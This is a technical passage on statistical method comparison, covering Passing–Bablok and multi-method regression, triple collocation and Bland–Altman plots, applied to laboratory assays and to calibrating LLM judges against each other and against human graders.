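Repeated measurements can supply part of what is missing. If a laboratory measures each sample several times with each instrument, it can estimate the error variances directly from the spread among the repeats. A team can also run a judge several times on the same text, but the spread then reflects only the variation between runs. It misses errors the judge makes every time, such as misreading a sarcastic answer in the same way. The team also shouldn't enter the repeats as separate items. *Method comparison with repeated measurements* (Baumdicker and Hölker, 2019) shows that slopes between repeats of one sample carry no information about the relation between the methods and can pull the Passing–Bablok estimate towards 1.

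### When quality is not normally distributed

Reiersol's negative result is limited to normal data. If quality is skewed, for instance because most answers are decent and a few are terrible, the third moments contain information that the variances don't. Let *x* and *y* be the two graders' scores, each measured from its own mean. If the errors are independent, they drop out of the averages of *xy*² and *x*²*y*, and

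true slope = average of *xy*² / average of *x*²*y*.

Koopmans and Reiersol prove a general version for normal errors, in which any nonzero cumulant of this kind, from the third order up, is enough. (The third cumulant is the same as the third moment about the mean.) *Identification of Linear Regressions with Errors in all Variables* (2014) cites a later proof by Schennach and Hu that the slope is identifiable if and only if either quality is non-normal or both errors are. Statisticians have also built efficient estimators for normal errors and non-normal quality, according to *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem for Semiparametric Mixtures* (2024).

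Dufey doesn't use this route because higher moments are hard to estimate precisely. The precision depends on the skewness. Suppose quality follows a gamma distribution with a moderate skewness of 0.5, and the graders have error variances of 0.1 and 0.9 as before. With 1,000 items, the standard error of the third-moment slope is then about 0.13, which is barely enough to tell 1 from 1.31. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 6,700 items. Outliers are a worse problem, because the formula multiplies three deviations together. If B returned stray zeros, six units below B's average, on 14 of the 1,000 items, and A scored each of those items one unit above A's average, the estimated slope would more than double. The skewness also has to come from quality itself, and graders that give most items the top score produce skewed scores whatever the distribution of quality.

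### Three graders with independent errors

A third grader changes the position, even with normal data. In the model, a covariance between two graders contains only their slopes and the variance of quality, because independent errors drop out. Write *s*_AB for the covariance between A's and B's scores. Dividing one covariance by another cancels everything except two slopes:

slope of B against A = *s*_BC / *s*_AC

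Grader C here acts as a neutral third party. The analyst compares how strongly B and A each move with C, and B's extra noise makes no difference because C doesn't share it. Once the slopes are known, so are the errors. Grader A's own error variance is

*s*_AA − *s*_AB *s*_AC / *s*_BC

and its squared correlation with latent quality is

*s*_AB *s*_AC / (*s*_AA *s*_BC).

The last formula gives a correlation with something nobody has observed. *Extended triple collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014) derived it for geophysics, where researchers compare ocean winds measured by buoys and satellites with the winds in a weather forecast. Psychologists call the same model one-factor analysis. The formula works because three graders supply six variances and covariances, and only six of the seven unknowns need to be estimated. The seventh is the unit for quality, which the analyst can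 choose. The formulas don't require normal data, but they do require a straight-line relation and scores with equal steps, so ordinal ratings need further assumptions. Latent-class models apply similar reasoning to yes-or-no labels.

If a grader C with a slope of 1 and an error variance of 0.1 is added to the earlier example, all three covariances equal 1, so every covariance ratio gives the correct slope of 1. The formulas also give B's correct error variance, 0.9, and correlations with quality of 0.95 for A and C and 0.73 for B.

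Grubbs's estimator also improves with a third instrument. It still assumes slopes of 1, and now estimates A's error variance as *s*_AA + *s*_BC − *s*_AB − *s*_AC, which is the covariance of the differences A − B and A − C. Quality cancels out of both differences, so a varied set of items no longer makes the estimate less precise. When A's error variance is 0.1, two graders and 100 items give a standard error of 0.106, and roughly one sample in six would give a negative estimate. A third grader reduces the standard error to 0.046. Lombard and Potgieter also find, in *Another look at the Grubbs estimators*, that the two-instrument version often needs very large samples. O'Bryon kept negative estimates in the output so that users could pool them across data sets, and suggested small samples, recording errors and outliers as possible causes.

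### Why mPBR does not use the third grader in this way

Multi-method Passing–Bablok regression (mPBR) fits all three graders at once, but it still assumes that errors are proportional to slopes. The consequence is easy to calculate with a non-robust relative of mPBR, reduced major axis regression for many methods, which chooses factors that give every grader's rescaled scores the same covariance with the panel mean. If A and C have a factor of 1 and B has a factor of *b*, A's covariance with the panel mean is (1.1 + *b* + 1)/3, and B's is *b*(1 + 1.9*b* + 1)/3. These are equal when *b* is 0.82, so B gets a slope of 1/0.82, or 1.22. For normal data, mPBR has the same solution. With these factors, the panel mean is uncorrelated with the deviations from it, which makes them independent when the data are normal, so the terms of the mPBR equation also cancel.

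Adding the third grader therefore lowers the false slope from 1.31 to 1.22, while the covariance ratios give 1. Larger panels reduce the error further, but adding items has no effect on it. If every grader except B has an error variance of 0.1, B's slope is 1.14 in a panel of five and 1.07 in a panel of ten.

However, mPBR resists outliers. In the invented panel with the stray zero on item 5, the covariance of A and B is 100 and the covariance of B and C is −10, so the covariance ratio gives C a slope of −0.1 against A, where mPBR finds the correct 0.5. Because outliers can distort covariances in this way, McColl and colleagues call removing them "very important", and their procedure alternates between estimation and outlier removal. They cite a recommended minimum of about 500 triplets of measurements and had between 32,317 and 76,947, far more than most teams that test graders have.

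Neither method is clearly better for a panel of LLM judges, which may well have both unequal noise and stray zeros. An analyst could run both after removing obvious failures. If mPBR gives a grader a slope of 1.22 and the covariance ratios give 1, unequal noise is a likely explanation. The analyst could also calculate the ratios from a robust estimate of the covariances, but the method would then no longer be connected to Passing–Bablok regression and laboratories' experience with it.

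### What the residuals contain

The residual plot gives a further check on unequal noise, and a little algebra shows how to read it. Suppose the analyst has found the correct slopes and intercepts. After rescaling and removal of the intercept, the score of grader μ on an item is *r* + *e*_μ, where *r* is latent quality and *e*_μ is the grader's error. The panel mean is *r* plus the average error of all N graders. Subtracting the mean removes *r*, which leaves

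residual = (1 − 1/N) × *e*_μ − (1/N) × (sum of the other graders' errors).

So every residual mixes the grader's own error, slightly shrunk, with a fraction of everyone else's. If the errors are independent,

residual variance = (1 − 1/N)² × own error variance + (1/N²) × (sum of the others' error variances).

In the panel with error variances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the noisy grader B has a residual variance of 0.42 and the precise graders have 0.16 each. The residual standard deviations are therefore 0.65 for B and 0.39 for the others, a ratio of 1.6, while the true ratio of error standard deviations is 3. Nearly two thirds of the variance in a precise grader's residuals comes from B. Using mPBR's slope of 1.22 for B instead of the correct 1 lowers the ratio to 1.55. The residuals also correlate negatively by construction. For three equally noisy, independent graders, any two sets of residuals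 correlate at −0.5, so such a correlation does not show that two judges have opposite preferences.

With three or more graders, the mixing can be undone. Let V be the sum of all residual variances times N/(N − 1), which equals the total of the graders' own error variances. Then

own error variance = (N × residual variance − V/N) / (N − 2).

For B this gives (3 × 0.422 − 1.1/3)/1, or 0.9, the correct value. The formula is another form of Grubbs's estimator for three or more instruments. With two graders the divisor is zero, because the two residuals are equal and opposite and so have the same variance, whichever grader is noisier.

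### Error that all the graders share

All of this assumes that the graders err independently. Suppose three judges all give extra credit for a confident tone. Each score is then the sum of the item's quality, a shared error (the tone bonus, which is the same for all three judges), and the judge's own error. Let quality have variance 1, the shared error variance 1, and each judge's own error variance 0.2. The table compares this panel with one that has no shared error but grades items that vary more in quality.

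| | Panel with shared error | Panel without |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of shared error | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of own error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correlation between any two judges | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation of residuals | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Each judge's correlation with quality | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Everything the team can calculate is the same for both panels. The judges' scores correlate at 2/2.2, or 0.91, because shared error contributes to their agreement just as quality does. The residuals have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 2/3), or 0.37, because subtracting the panel mean from each score removes the shared bonus for tone along with quality. McColl and colleagues' formula for the correlation with the truth gives 0.95 in both cases, which is right for the panel without shared error and far too high for the other.

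Neither more items nor a better statistic can distinguish the two panels. If the latent value is defined as each item's quality plus the shared error, the judges' scores follow Dufey's model exactly, with independent errors. Because this definition applies to each item separately, the result holds for any distribution, so the skewness that helped with two graders does not help here. The result also holds for any number of judges, and for judges with different slopes if each judge's slope applies to both quality and tone. The line that mPBR fits describes how the judges respond to quality and tone together, and the conversion between their scales is still correct for items of the same kind.

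Averaging doesn't remove the shared error either. The mean of the three judges correlates with quality at 0.70, compared with 0.67 for one judge, and the mean of infinitely many such judges would reach only 0.71. Shared errors are common in real panels, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes its title from them.

### Error that only some graders share

An error that two of three judges share changes the covariances between the scores, and the usual formulas then give wrong results. Suppose A and B are built on the same model and share an error with a variance of 0.5, while C is independent. All three have slopes of 1 and a separate error of their own with a variance of 0.2, and quality again has a variance of 1. C is the best judge, with a correlation with quality of 0.91 against 0.77 for A and B. But the covariance between A and B is 1.5, while the other two covariances are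 1, so the triple-collocation formula gives A and B a correlation with quality of 0.94 and C one of 0.75, which reverses the ranking. The covariance ratios give C a slope of 0.67 instead of 1, and mPBR, for normal data, gives a closer value of 0.79. C's residuals also have the widest band on the plot, 0.60 against 0.43, so a team that dropped the judge with the largest residuals would drop the best one.

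A fourth grader makes the problem visible. Four graders have six covariances, and Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2021), in *Quadruple collocation analysis of buoy, scatterometer, and NWP winds*, point out that only four of these are needed to find the slopes and the variance of quality. The two left over can serve as a test. If all errors are independent, then

*s*_AB *s*_CD = *s*_AC *s*_BD = *s*_AD *s*_BC.

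If the team adds a judge D that is just like C, the first product is 1.5 and the others are 1. The team then knows that some judges share errors, but not which ones. The same covariances would arise if A and B were the better judges, with independent errors and slopes of 1.22 on quality, while C and D had slopes of 0.82 and shared an error with a variance of 0.33.

Vogelzang and Stoffelen encountered this ambiguity with real instruments. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six equations, and 12 of them have a solution. They concluded that the two additional error covariances are of little use unless the analyst already knows which other correlations are negligible. They knew some of this from physics, because fine-resolution instruments detect small-scale winds that a coarse forecast misses. They could also estimate the size of this effect separately. For LLM judges, the nearest equivalent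 might be knowing which judges have the same base model, but that is little evidence of which errors they share with judges from other developers.

With more graders, a model can include more latent factors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 11 to 20 language models as judges and modelled their scores with one factor for quality and others for confounders such as length or style. Quality and length can be separated when the judges' relative sensitivities to one differ from their relative sensitivities to the other, because the two then produce different patterns in the covariances between the judges' scores. On 5,000 peer reviews of conference papers, one of the estimated confounders had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

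An analyst who finds several factors still has to decide which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually pick the factor that explains the largest share of the common variation, because they expect quality to affect all judges and a bias to be weaker or confined to some of them. If length affects the judges' scores more than quality does, this rule will pick length. When the rule is in doubt, they suggest favouring the factor that affects the judges most evenly, or using a small set of human ratings. In tests against human labels, their method had a lower error than averaging and majority voting on all six scoring benchmarks, so the largest factor was apparently a reasonable guess there. On SHP, a benchmark of human preferences, the version for continuous scores agreed with the human choice 54% of the time, below the 63% for simple averaging, while a second version that treats quality as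 a yes-or-no variable reached 70%, a difference that could only be found with the human labels.

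## What laboratory data and simulations show

Dufey applied multi-method Passing–Bablok regression (mPBR) to three sets of laboratory measurements. These examples can show how mPBR differs from separate pairwise fits and what its residual plot reveals in real data. They can't show whether its slopes are right, because the true slopes are unknown. Checking that requires a simulation, in which the researcher chooses the true slopes.

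### Six antibody tests

The most difficult data come from Ferrari, Clementi and colleagues (2021), who used six commercial antibody tests to measure 48 blood samples from people vaccinated against COVID-19 (*Harmonization of six quantitative SARS-CoV-2 serological assays using sera of vaccinated subjects*). The tests rank the samples quite differently. Dufey found Kendall's rank correlations from 0.5 to 0.79 between pairs of tests. This correlation is the share of sample pairs that two tests put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so at 0.5 two tests disagree about the order of one pair in four.

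With data this scattered, separate pairwise fits give inconsistent slopes. The slope between the DiaSorin Trimerics and Euroimmun tests is 0.88 (3.28/3.73) when calculated through the Diesse test, but 0.54 when the two tests are fitted directly. The first is more than 60% larger, and a laboratory could justify either. mPBR gives a single consistent set of slopes, most of them closer to 1 than the pairwise ones, but this doesn't make them more accurate.

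Dufey doubts that a straight line fits these data, and the residual plot supports this. At high antibody levels, the Trimerics and Euroimmun tests drift below the panel mean, while the Roche and DiaSorin S1/S2 tests drift above it. Ferrari and colleagues had already concluded that no single conversion factor could reconcile the tests on individual samples, and had found that the Diesse test saturates early. Yet Diesse and Roche have the highest rank correlation of any pair. A test that flattens out at high levels can still put most samples in the right order, so a high rank correlation is not evidence that a straight line fits.

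Dufey also used the fit to estimate a missing conversion factor. The manufacturers of five of the tests state how to convert their units to those of the World Health Organization (WHO), and Dufey combined these factors with the fitted slopes to get 4.04 for the sixth test, DiaSorin S1/S2. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the other five factors, which are based on a WHO standard made from the plasma of recovered patients. Ferrari and colleagues made a second standard from the blood of vaccinated people, and for the Siemens test the two standards gave factors that differed 3.4-fold. Because Dufey took a geometric mean over five tests, switching standards for Siemens alone would change the 4.04 by a factor of about 1.3.

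The right conversion therefore depends on whose blood is tested. Dittadi (2022), in *Harmonization of Determination of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*, found the same with another pair of tests. After conversion to WHO units, their results matched well for vaccinated people, but for patients they differed by a median factor of 2.23, and by a factor of more than 5.6 in one sample in ten. I expect LLM judges to be at least as sensitive to the kind of item, so a conversion fitted on essays may fail on code.

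Ferrari and colleagues also tested whether each sample stopped the virus from infecting cells, which gave them evidence from outside the panel. All six tests predicted neutralisation fairly well. The chance that a neutralising sample got a higher reading than a non-neutralising one ranged from 89% to 94%. The differences between tests were not statistically significant, although a study of 48 samples could easily miss a real difference. Tests that agree poorly with each other can thus be about equally useful for the same purpose, which mPBR could not have shown.

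### Eleven samples from newborns

Doctors measure bilirubin, the pigment behind jaundice, to decide which newborns need treatment. Dufey reanalysed 11 plasma samples that laboratories had measured on seven instruments. The mPBR lines almost coincide with the pairwise ones, differing slightly only in comparisons with the VITROS 5600. When instruments agree closely about the samples, requiring the lines to be consistent with each other barely changes them. However, the match is only weak evidence that the slopes are correct, because both techniques assume that errors are proportional to slopes and would both be wrong if that assumption failed.

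In the residual plot, the VITROS points scatter more widely than those of the other instruments. Dufey attributes this to lower precision. But the VITROS measured each sample only once, so the scatter could also come from substances in particular samples that affect this instrument every time. Similarly, a wide band for one LLM judge could come from random variation between runs or from consistent errors on particular items, and running the judge again on the same items would help to distinguish the two.

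The slopes differ enough between instruments to matter for treatment, but Dufey gives no confidence intervals for them.

### Explaining the slopes

For the third data set, 150 blood samples, the methods differed in known ways: two ways of preparing the sample (A and B), two instrument platforms (X and Y) and six lots of reagent. Dufey fitted all the methods at once and then treated the fitted slopes as data, in an ordinary regression:

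log slope = constant + *q*₁ × (1 if preparation B) + *q*₂ × (1 if platform Y)

The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so exponentiating a coefficient gives an average ratio of slopes. This ratio was 0.965 for preparation B against A and 0.978 for platform Y against X. Changing both should multiply the slope by 0.965 × 0.978, or 0.944. This multiplication relies on the compatibility of the mPBR slopes.

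Dufey reports no standard errors for the two ratios, so it is unclear whether the 2.2% difference between platforms is due to chance. The regression also has no term for reagent lot. A ratio of 0.965 doesn't show which preparation gives the right concentration.

This design suits AI graders well, because a team can combine models and prompts freely and have every combination grade the same items. Suppose mPBR gives four graders these slopes, relative to model 1 with prompt P:

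| | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If model and prompt acted independently, the last slope would be 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. It is 0.60, so prompt Q compresses the scale more on model 2. A regression like Dufey's, with no interaction term, would give an average prompt effect of 0.82 and would not show that the effect is 0.90 on model 1 and 0.75 on model 2. If there were two versions of each model, making eight graders, the team should estimate the effect of an update separately for each model, because the two developers' updates are unrelated.

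mPBR gives noisier graders steeper slopes, so the team could mistake an update that only made a judge less erratic for one that narrowed its scale. The usual standard errors from the second regression would also be wrong, because all the slopes come from the same items. If a few odd essays happen to suit prompt Q, for example, they shift the slopes of every grader that uses it. The team can correct the standard errors by resampling the items and repeating both steps each time.

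### An interval that contains 1

Simulations support the two-method estimate better than they support the conclusions laboratories draw from it. Cesana and Antonelli (2025), in *Requiem for the Passing–Bablok nonparametric regression in assessing the agreement*, simulated pairs of methods with various slopes, intercepts and amounts of error, and fitted Passing–Bablok, Theil, least-squares and Deming regression. The Passing–Bablok estimates were nearly unbiased, much like those from Deming regression. However, the simulations kept the two methods' variances equal, so they did not test the technique's main weakness, which is unequal variances. Rounding is another weakness, and it is relevant to LLM judges because many of them give one-digit scores. According to Pioda (2024), in *Requiem for Passing Bablok (for most cases)*, the inventors tested their procedure on seven-digit random numbers,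 and data with only two or three digits bias both the slope and its confidence interval.

Laboratories commonly declare that two methods agree if the 95% confidence interval for the slope contains 1 and the one for the intercept contains 0. Cesana and Antonelli's main objection is that laboratories using this rule start by assuming agreement and then look for evidence against it, so a study with too little data to find any evidence ends in a declaration of agreement.

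A slope passes if its 95% interval contains 1, so testing fewer answers can make it easier to pass. Suppose two judges' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and the fitted slope is 0.85. With 12 answers, the interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.11, and the slope passes. With 300 answers and the same fitted slope, the interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.90, and the slope fails.

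An equivalence test assumes that the slopes differ too much unless the data show otherwise. The team first decides how large a difference it can tolerate, say slopes between 0.95 and 1.05, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside that margin. The result from the 12 answers is inconclusive because their interval also contains 0.7. The 300 answers show that the slopes differ by more than the team can accept.

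Such a test needs far more data. If the true slope is exactly 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the team needs about 1,100 items for a 90% chance of getting the interval inside that margin, and about 2,900 if the correlation is 0.7. Cesana and Antonelli likewise found that Passing–Bablok intervals were too wide to lie within sensible margins, and that the usual rule flagged a difference too rarely when the true slope was below 0.95 or above 1.05.

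Very large studies have the opposite problem. Raymaekers and Dufey analysed 55,808 patient samples that four laboratories had measured with two tests. The slope was 0.994, with an interval from 0.992 to 0.996. Under the usual rule, the tests disagree because the interval excludes 1, although few laboratories would care about a difference of 0.6%.

The laboratories also differed more than the pooled slope showed, with separate slopes ranging from 0.973 to 1.029 across the four. Raymaekers and Dufey noticed this when they calculated how much each sample affected the pooled slope and found that the samples that raised it strongly came mostly from one laboratory. A team comparing AI graders could check in the same way whether the items that most affect the slope are mostly of one type.

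A slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0 mean that two judges share a scale, but don't show how closely their scores agree on each answer. If each judge also had independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, their scores for the same answer would differ by up to about 28 points in 95% of cases, and more items would not reduce that. For this reason, Cesana and Antonelli hold that the regression cannot establish equivalence for individual samples, which they consider the better standard. MedCalc's *Passing–Bablok Regression*, a guide to the method, likewise says that deciding whether methods are interchangeable requires limits of agreement and an acceptance criterion set in advance.

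Rigo-Bonnin, Durán-Espín and colleagues (2026), in *Comparability, compatibility, equivalence and interchangeability*, call two methods interchangeable if swapping one for the other leaves clinical decisions stable. Methods are not even comparable, in their terms, unless they measure the same quantity and trace their calibration to a common source. LLM judges have no common calibration, and whether two of them measure the same quantity is usually in dispute. A team could still test whether decisions stay the same when it swaps one judge for another. If the pass mark is 50, it would check how far the judges' scores differ at 50 instead of looking at the slope. A judge with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of 5 relative to another judge gives, on average, 50 where the other gives 50 and 86 where the other gives 90.

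### Repeated measurements

A small study can look large if the team grades the same items many times. Baumdicker and Hölker propose a version of Passing–Bablok regression that leaves out the slopes between repeats of the same sample. In one of their simulations, the true slope was 0.8, and the data were 180 measurements of one sample and 20 of another. The ordinary version gave an average slope of 0.89, and its 95% interval contained the true value only 77% of the time. Their version gave an average of 0.80, and its interval contained the true value 95% of the time.

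With ten samples and 100 measurements of each, the two versions gave almost the same slope, because only about a tenth of the pairs came from the same sample. If a team ran each judge five times on several hundred items, the bias in the slope would be negligible. The confidence interval is a more serious concern, because a judge's runs on the same item can share errors, and the repeats in these simulations did not. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole items, with all their runs.

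Baumdicker and Hölker use the rule that Cesana and Antonelli reject, which passes a slope if its interval contains 1. When Baumdicker and Hölker doubled the error in their simulated study with 180 and 20 measurements, even the corrected interval contained 1 in about 70% of runs. The rule would therefore usually have passed a true slope of 0.8, despite the 200 measurements. In a separate critique of the CLSI guideline, Cesana, Antonelli and Ferraro still insist on repeated measurements, to tell real bias from the effect of unequal noise.

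### Intervals for a whole panel

All of this applies even more to mPBR, because less is known about its uncertainty. For two methods, Dufey derived formulas for the variance of the estimates in 2020, and on the 55,808 samples they gave almost the same interval as the bootstrap. For three or more methods, only the bootstrap is available, and nobody has shown how often a bootstrap interval from a small panel study would contain the true slope. With 11 samples, the interval may be unreliable, because a typical resample contains only seven different samples.

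Dufey also calls confidence limits for slopes of this kind "highly problematic". If the items hardly differ in quality, the scores contain almost no information about the slope, and no procedure that always returns a finite interval can guarantee its coverage. A team should therefore choose items that vary widely in quality before deciding how many resamples to use.

For equivalence testing, mPBR has one advantage over pairwise fits. With five judges, all ten pairwise slopes must lie within the margin before the team can call the panel equivalent. Because mPBR's slopes are consistent, the ratio of the largest to the smallest covers every pair. The team can calculate this ratio in each resample and check that at least 95% of the ratios are below 1.05. Random error inflates the ratio, so the check is conservative and will probably need more items than a comparison of two judges.

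## Difference plots of LLM grades, and what their scatter contains

Researchers have used the Bland–Altman plot, a tool from clinical laboratories, to check LLM judges. The published plots each compare one model with human graders, even in studies that tested three models.

### Published difference plots

*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) compares grades from three models and human reviewers for 160 abstracts from a research conference at a children's hospital. The rubric had seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and the composite score was their average. Each model graded every abstract, as did two reviewers chosen at random from a group of fourteen. The plots show each model's composite score minus the mean of the two reviewers' scores.

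| Model | Mean difference from humans | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.24 | −0.99 to 1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.42 | −0.94 to 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.02 | −1.13 to 1.08 |

The average differences are small, but ChatGPT's score for a single abstract could easily be a point below the reviewers' or almost a point and a half above, on a scale only four points long. Some of this scatter comes from the reviewers, who differed in strictness and each graded between 1 and 28 abstracts. An abstract's human score therefore depended partly on who read it, so even a perfect judge would have had fairly wide limits of agreement.

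Narrow limits are not always a good sign either. If a judge gave every abstract the same score, its differences from the humans would vary exactly as much as the human scores do. A judge whose scores are as spread out as the humans' has narrower limits than that constant judge only if its correlation with the humans is above 0.5. Claude had the narrowest limits and the least varied scores of the three models, so part of its advantage may come from using less of the scale.

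Liu and colleagues also tested whether the scatter changes with the level of the scores, by correlating the absolute differences with the mean. The correlation was −0.16 for ChatGPT, which agreed slightly better with the humans on stronger abstracts, and 0.03 for Claude. They warn that the top of the scale could produce such a pattern by itself, because two scores that average nearly 5 must both be close to 5.

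That test concerns the width of the scatter. Testing for proportional bias, where one grader's scores move further above or below the other's as the level rises, requires the signed differences. Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, regressed these differences on the means for 1,423 articles. Three models had scored each article's methods on an established checklist with a maximum of 18 points. The human scores came from earlier reviews, where two people had nearly always agreed on them after scoring separately.

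| Grader | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean difference from humans | p-value for trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 11.79 | 2.00 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 11.65 | 2.02 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.32 | 2.02 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.72 | 1.75 | 0.93 | below 0.001 |

Only Gemini showed a trend. It scored the weaker articles well above the humans, and the gap shrank as quality rose.

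Yoshioka, Honson and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions*, but with only eight answers and one human grader. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were about choosing spectacles for a patient, and three versions of ChatGPT then marked them. Their marks were close to the human's for the better answers but higher for the poorer ones. The human's marks ranged from 45 to 85, and those of the oldest version, GPT-3.5, from 70 to 90. Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that models trained to avoid harming users may be less likely to give low marks. However, the marks from the newest version, o1, ranged from 60 to 100, which is as wide as the human's range, and eight answers are too few to tell whether a narrow range is due to chance.

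### What a sloping plot can mean

The test for proportional bias is less informative than it looks. The covariance between the difference and the mean is

(judge's variance − humans' variance) / 2,

so the trend line slopes exactly when the two standard deviations differ. In the study of 1,423 articles, GPT-5 and Claude had almost the same standard deviation as the humans, while Gemini's was 12.5% smaller. As with the slope in Passing–Bablok regression, a smaller standard deviation can come from a narrower scale or from less noise.

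The published figures imply a covariance of about 2.6 between Gemini's scores and the humans'. If the errors are independent and everything is normally distributed, any true slope from 0.64 to 1.19 fits these data. With a slope of 1, Gemini's error variance would be about 0.5 and the humans' about 1.4, and the trend on the plot would come entirely from the humans' larger errors. Gemini would still be lenient by 0.93 points, but by the same amount for good and bad articles. The flat plots for GPT-5 and Claude are just as inconclusive, because a grader with a narrower scale and more noise can have the same standard deviation as the humans.

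Comparing groups of items avoids this problem, since random errors largely cancel in group averages. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared raw output from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from finished software, with versions that a language model had cleaned up. An LLM judge and one human scored both versions of 20 pieces of code. They ranked the versions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but the average gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. Unequal noise in the two graders' scores can't explain a ratio that large between averages.

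The 2.8 would be a good estimate of the judge's slope relative to the human's if neither grader reacted in some special way to raw decompiler output. That is doubtful, because nearly all the disagreement was about the raw versions. At least one grader must be wrong about them, and the scores don't show which.

### No regression with errors on both axes so far

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web in December 2026 found no study that applies mPBR, Passing–Bablok regression or Deming regression to LLM judges. The nearest thing is in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which fits

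human score = α + β × judge score + residual

for each combination of judge and rubric. Like ordinary least squares, this treats the judge's score as free of error. It suits the paper's purpose, predicting what a human would have said, but β doesn't measure the judge's scale alone.

Data suitable for mPBR already exist. The studies of abstracts and articles each have scores from three models and the humans on the same items. Each study includes three of the six possible pairwise plots, omitting those that compare the models with each other. If all the slopes are about 1, a residual plot of the 1,423 articles would put the humans about 0.33 points below the panel mean, GPT-5 0.47 below, Claude 0.20 above and Gemini 0.60 above. The published plots set the humans at zero because they show each model's difference from the humans.

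It is reasonable to treat the human raters as one more fallible method, because human panels can differ considerably. Narayanan compared two panels that rated the same summaries and found that the three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the LLM judge did.

### Measurement error in a grader that repeats itself

The simplest kind of measurement error is the scatter that appears when a technician measures the same sample again. Some LLM judges show hardly any. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, grade 300 answers three times each on a 100-point scale. Llama gave the same grade all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%.

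Nine people also marked every answer, and their marks correlated 0.97 with each other on average. Llama's marks averaged 23.0 points above the mean human mark and had a correlation of only 0.28 with it. Qwen's averaged 9.5 points above, with a correlation of only 0.34. The confidence intervals for these average differences imply that the differences had standard deviations of about 24 points for Llama and 22 for Qwen. On a Bland–Altman plot, the limits of agreement would therefore run from about −24 to 70 for Llama and from −33 to 52 for Qwen. Variation between runs explains almost none of this scatter.

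So a grader's score has to contain other kinds of error:

score = latent quality + constant leniency + effect of prompt wording + stable item error + variation between runs

Suppose an essay deserves 65 and the slope is 1. The judge grades every essay 5 points too high, and this team's wording of the instructions adds 2. The judge also misreads this essay's irony on every run, which adds 3, and chance subtracts 1 on this run. The resulting grade is 74.

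| Kind of variation | How a team can measure it | Where it goes in mPBR |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs | Repeat the same prompt | Error |
| Prompt wording | Paraphrase the instructions | Intercept, slope or error |
| Stable item error | Compare with labels, or partly with other graders | Error |
| Constant leniency | Compare with labels, or partly with other graders | Intercept |

Duplicate runs measure only the first of these. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, GPT-4o scored 20 abstracts of surgical trials for completeness. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores match perfectly, was 0.91 among its three runs and 0.94 between two experts. Its agreement with the experts, measured by a similar coefficient, was only 0.71. How much a judge varies between runs depends on the model and its settings. Yoshioka and colleagues found substantial variation when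 the same version of ChatGPT marked the same answer again.

A team that uses only one prompt can't measure how much its wording affects the scores. Zhu proposes having a judge grade 210 answers under three paraphrases of the same instructions, then splitting the variance of the scores into parts for answers, phrasings and a remainder. In simulation, this detected the effect of wording even for a judge that always gives the same score under the same prompt. Repeated runs of one prompt would have made that judge look perfectly reliable. But three phrasings give only a rough estimate. When the true variance due to phrasing was 0.175, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183 across simulated studies.

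In that simulation, a paraphrase moved all of the judge's scores up or down together. A real paraphrase might change the scores of only some answers. The remainder would then include that effect along with variation between runs. The team would also have to repeat each phrasing to separate the two.

Stable item errors can be much larger than differences in leniency. Huang, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders*, tested six models on three simulated cases from a surgical oral exam. The same six models and three surgeons then graded all 18 performances from 0 to 3. Differences in the graders' overall leniency made up 5.6% of the total sum of squares, and disagreement about which examinees did better made up 36.0%. The large number of grader-examinee combinations inflates the second figure by chance, but after correction it was still 23%, compared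 with 9% for real differences between the examinees.

Some of that disagreement comes from differences in how widely graders spread their scores, not from item error, and it can arise even when the graders rank the examinees in the same order. mPBR would remove this part by fitting a slope for each grader. Huang and colleagues had each grader score each performance only once, so their data can't separate variation between runs from a stable error on a single performance.

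Constant leniency is visible only as a difference between graders. Without the human marks, Tiwari could have seen that Llama's marks averaged 13.5 points higher than Qwen's, but not that both judges were more lenient than the humans. In mPBR the intercepts add up to zero, so they don't show any leniency that the whole panel shares.

### Which kinds of variation break the assumptions

mPBR has an intercept for each grader, so constant leniency causes it no trouble. Variation between runs fits most of its assumptions too, because two judges' random draws have nothing to do with each other. The assumption it breaks is that any two graders' error variances have the same ratio on every item. Llama's three marks were identical on 292 of the 300 answers, but on the other eight they had an average standard deviation of about 10 points. If each judge wavers on a few answers of its own, the ratio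 changes from answer to answer. This hardly matters as long as variation between runs is such a small part of the total error.

Stable item errors are harder to fit into the model. If a judge always gives an answer the same score, its error on that answer is a fixed number with no variance. The model's error variance must then describe how the judge's errors differ among items of the same kind. The analyst has to assume that these errors are unrelated across items and across graders, and that the ratio of the graders' error variances is the same for every kind of item.

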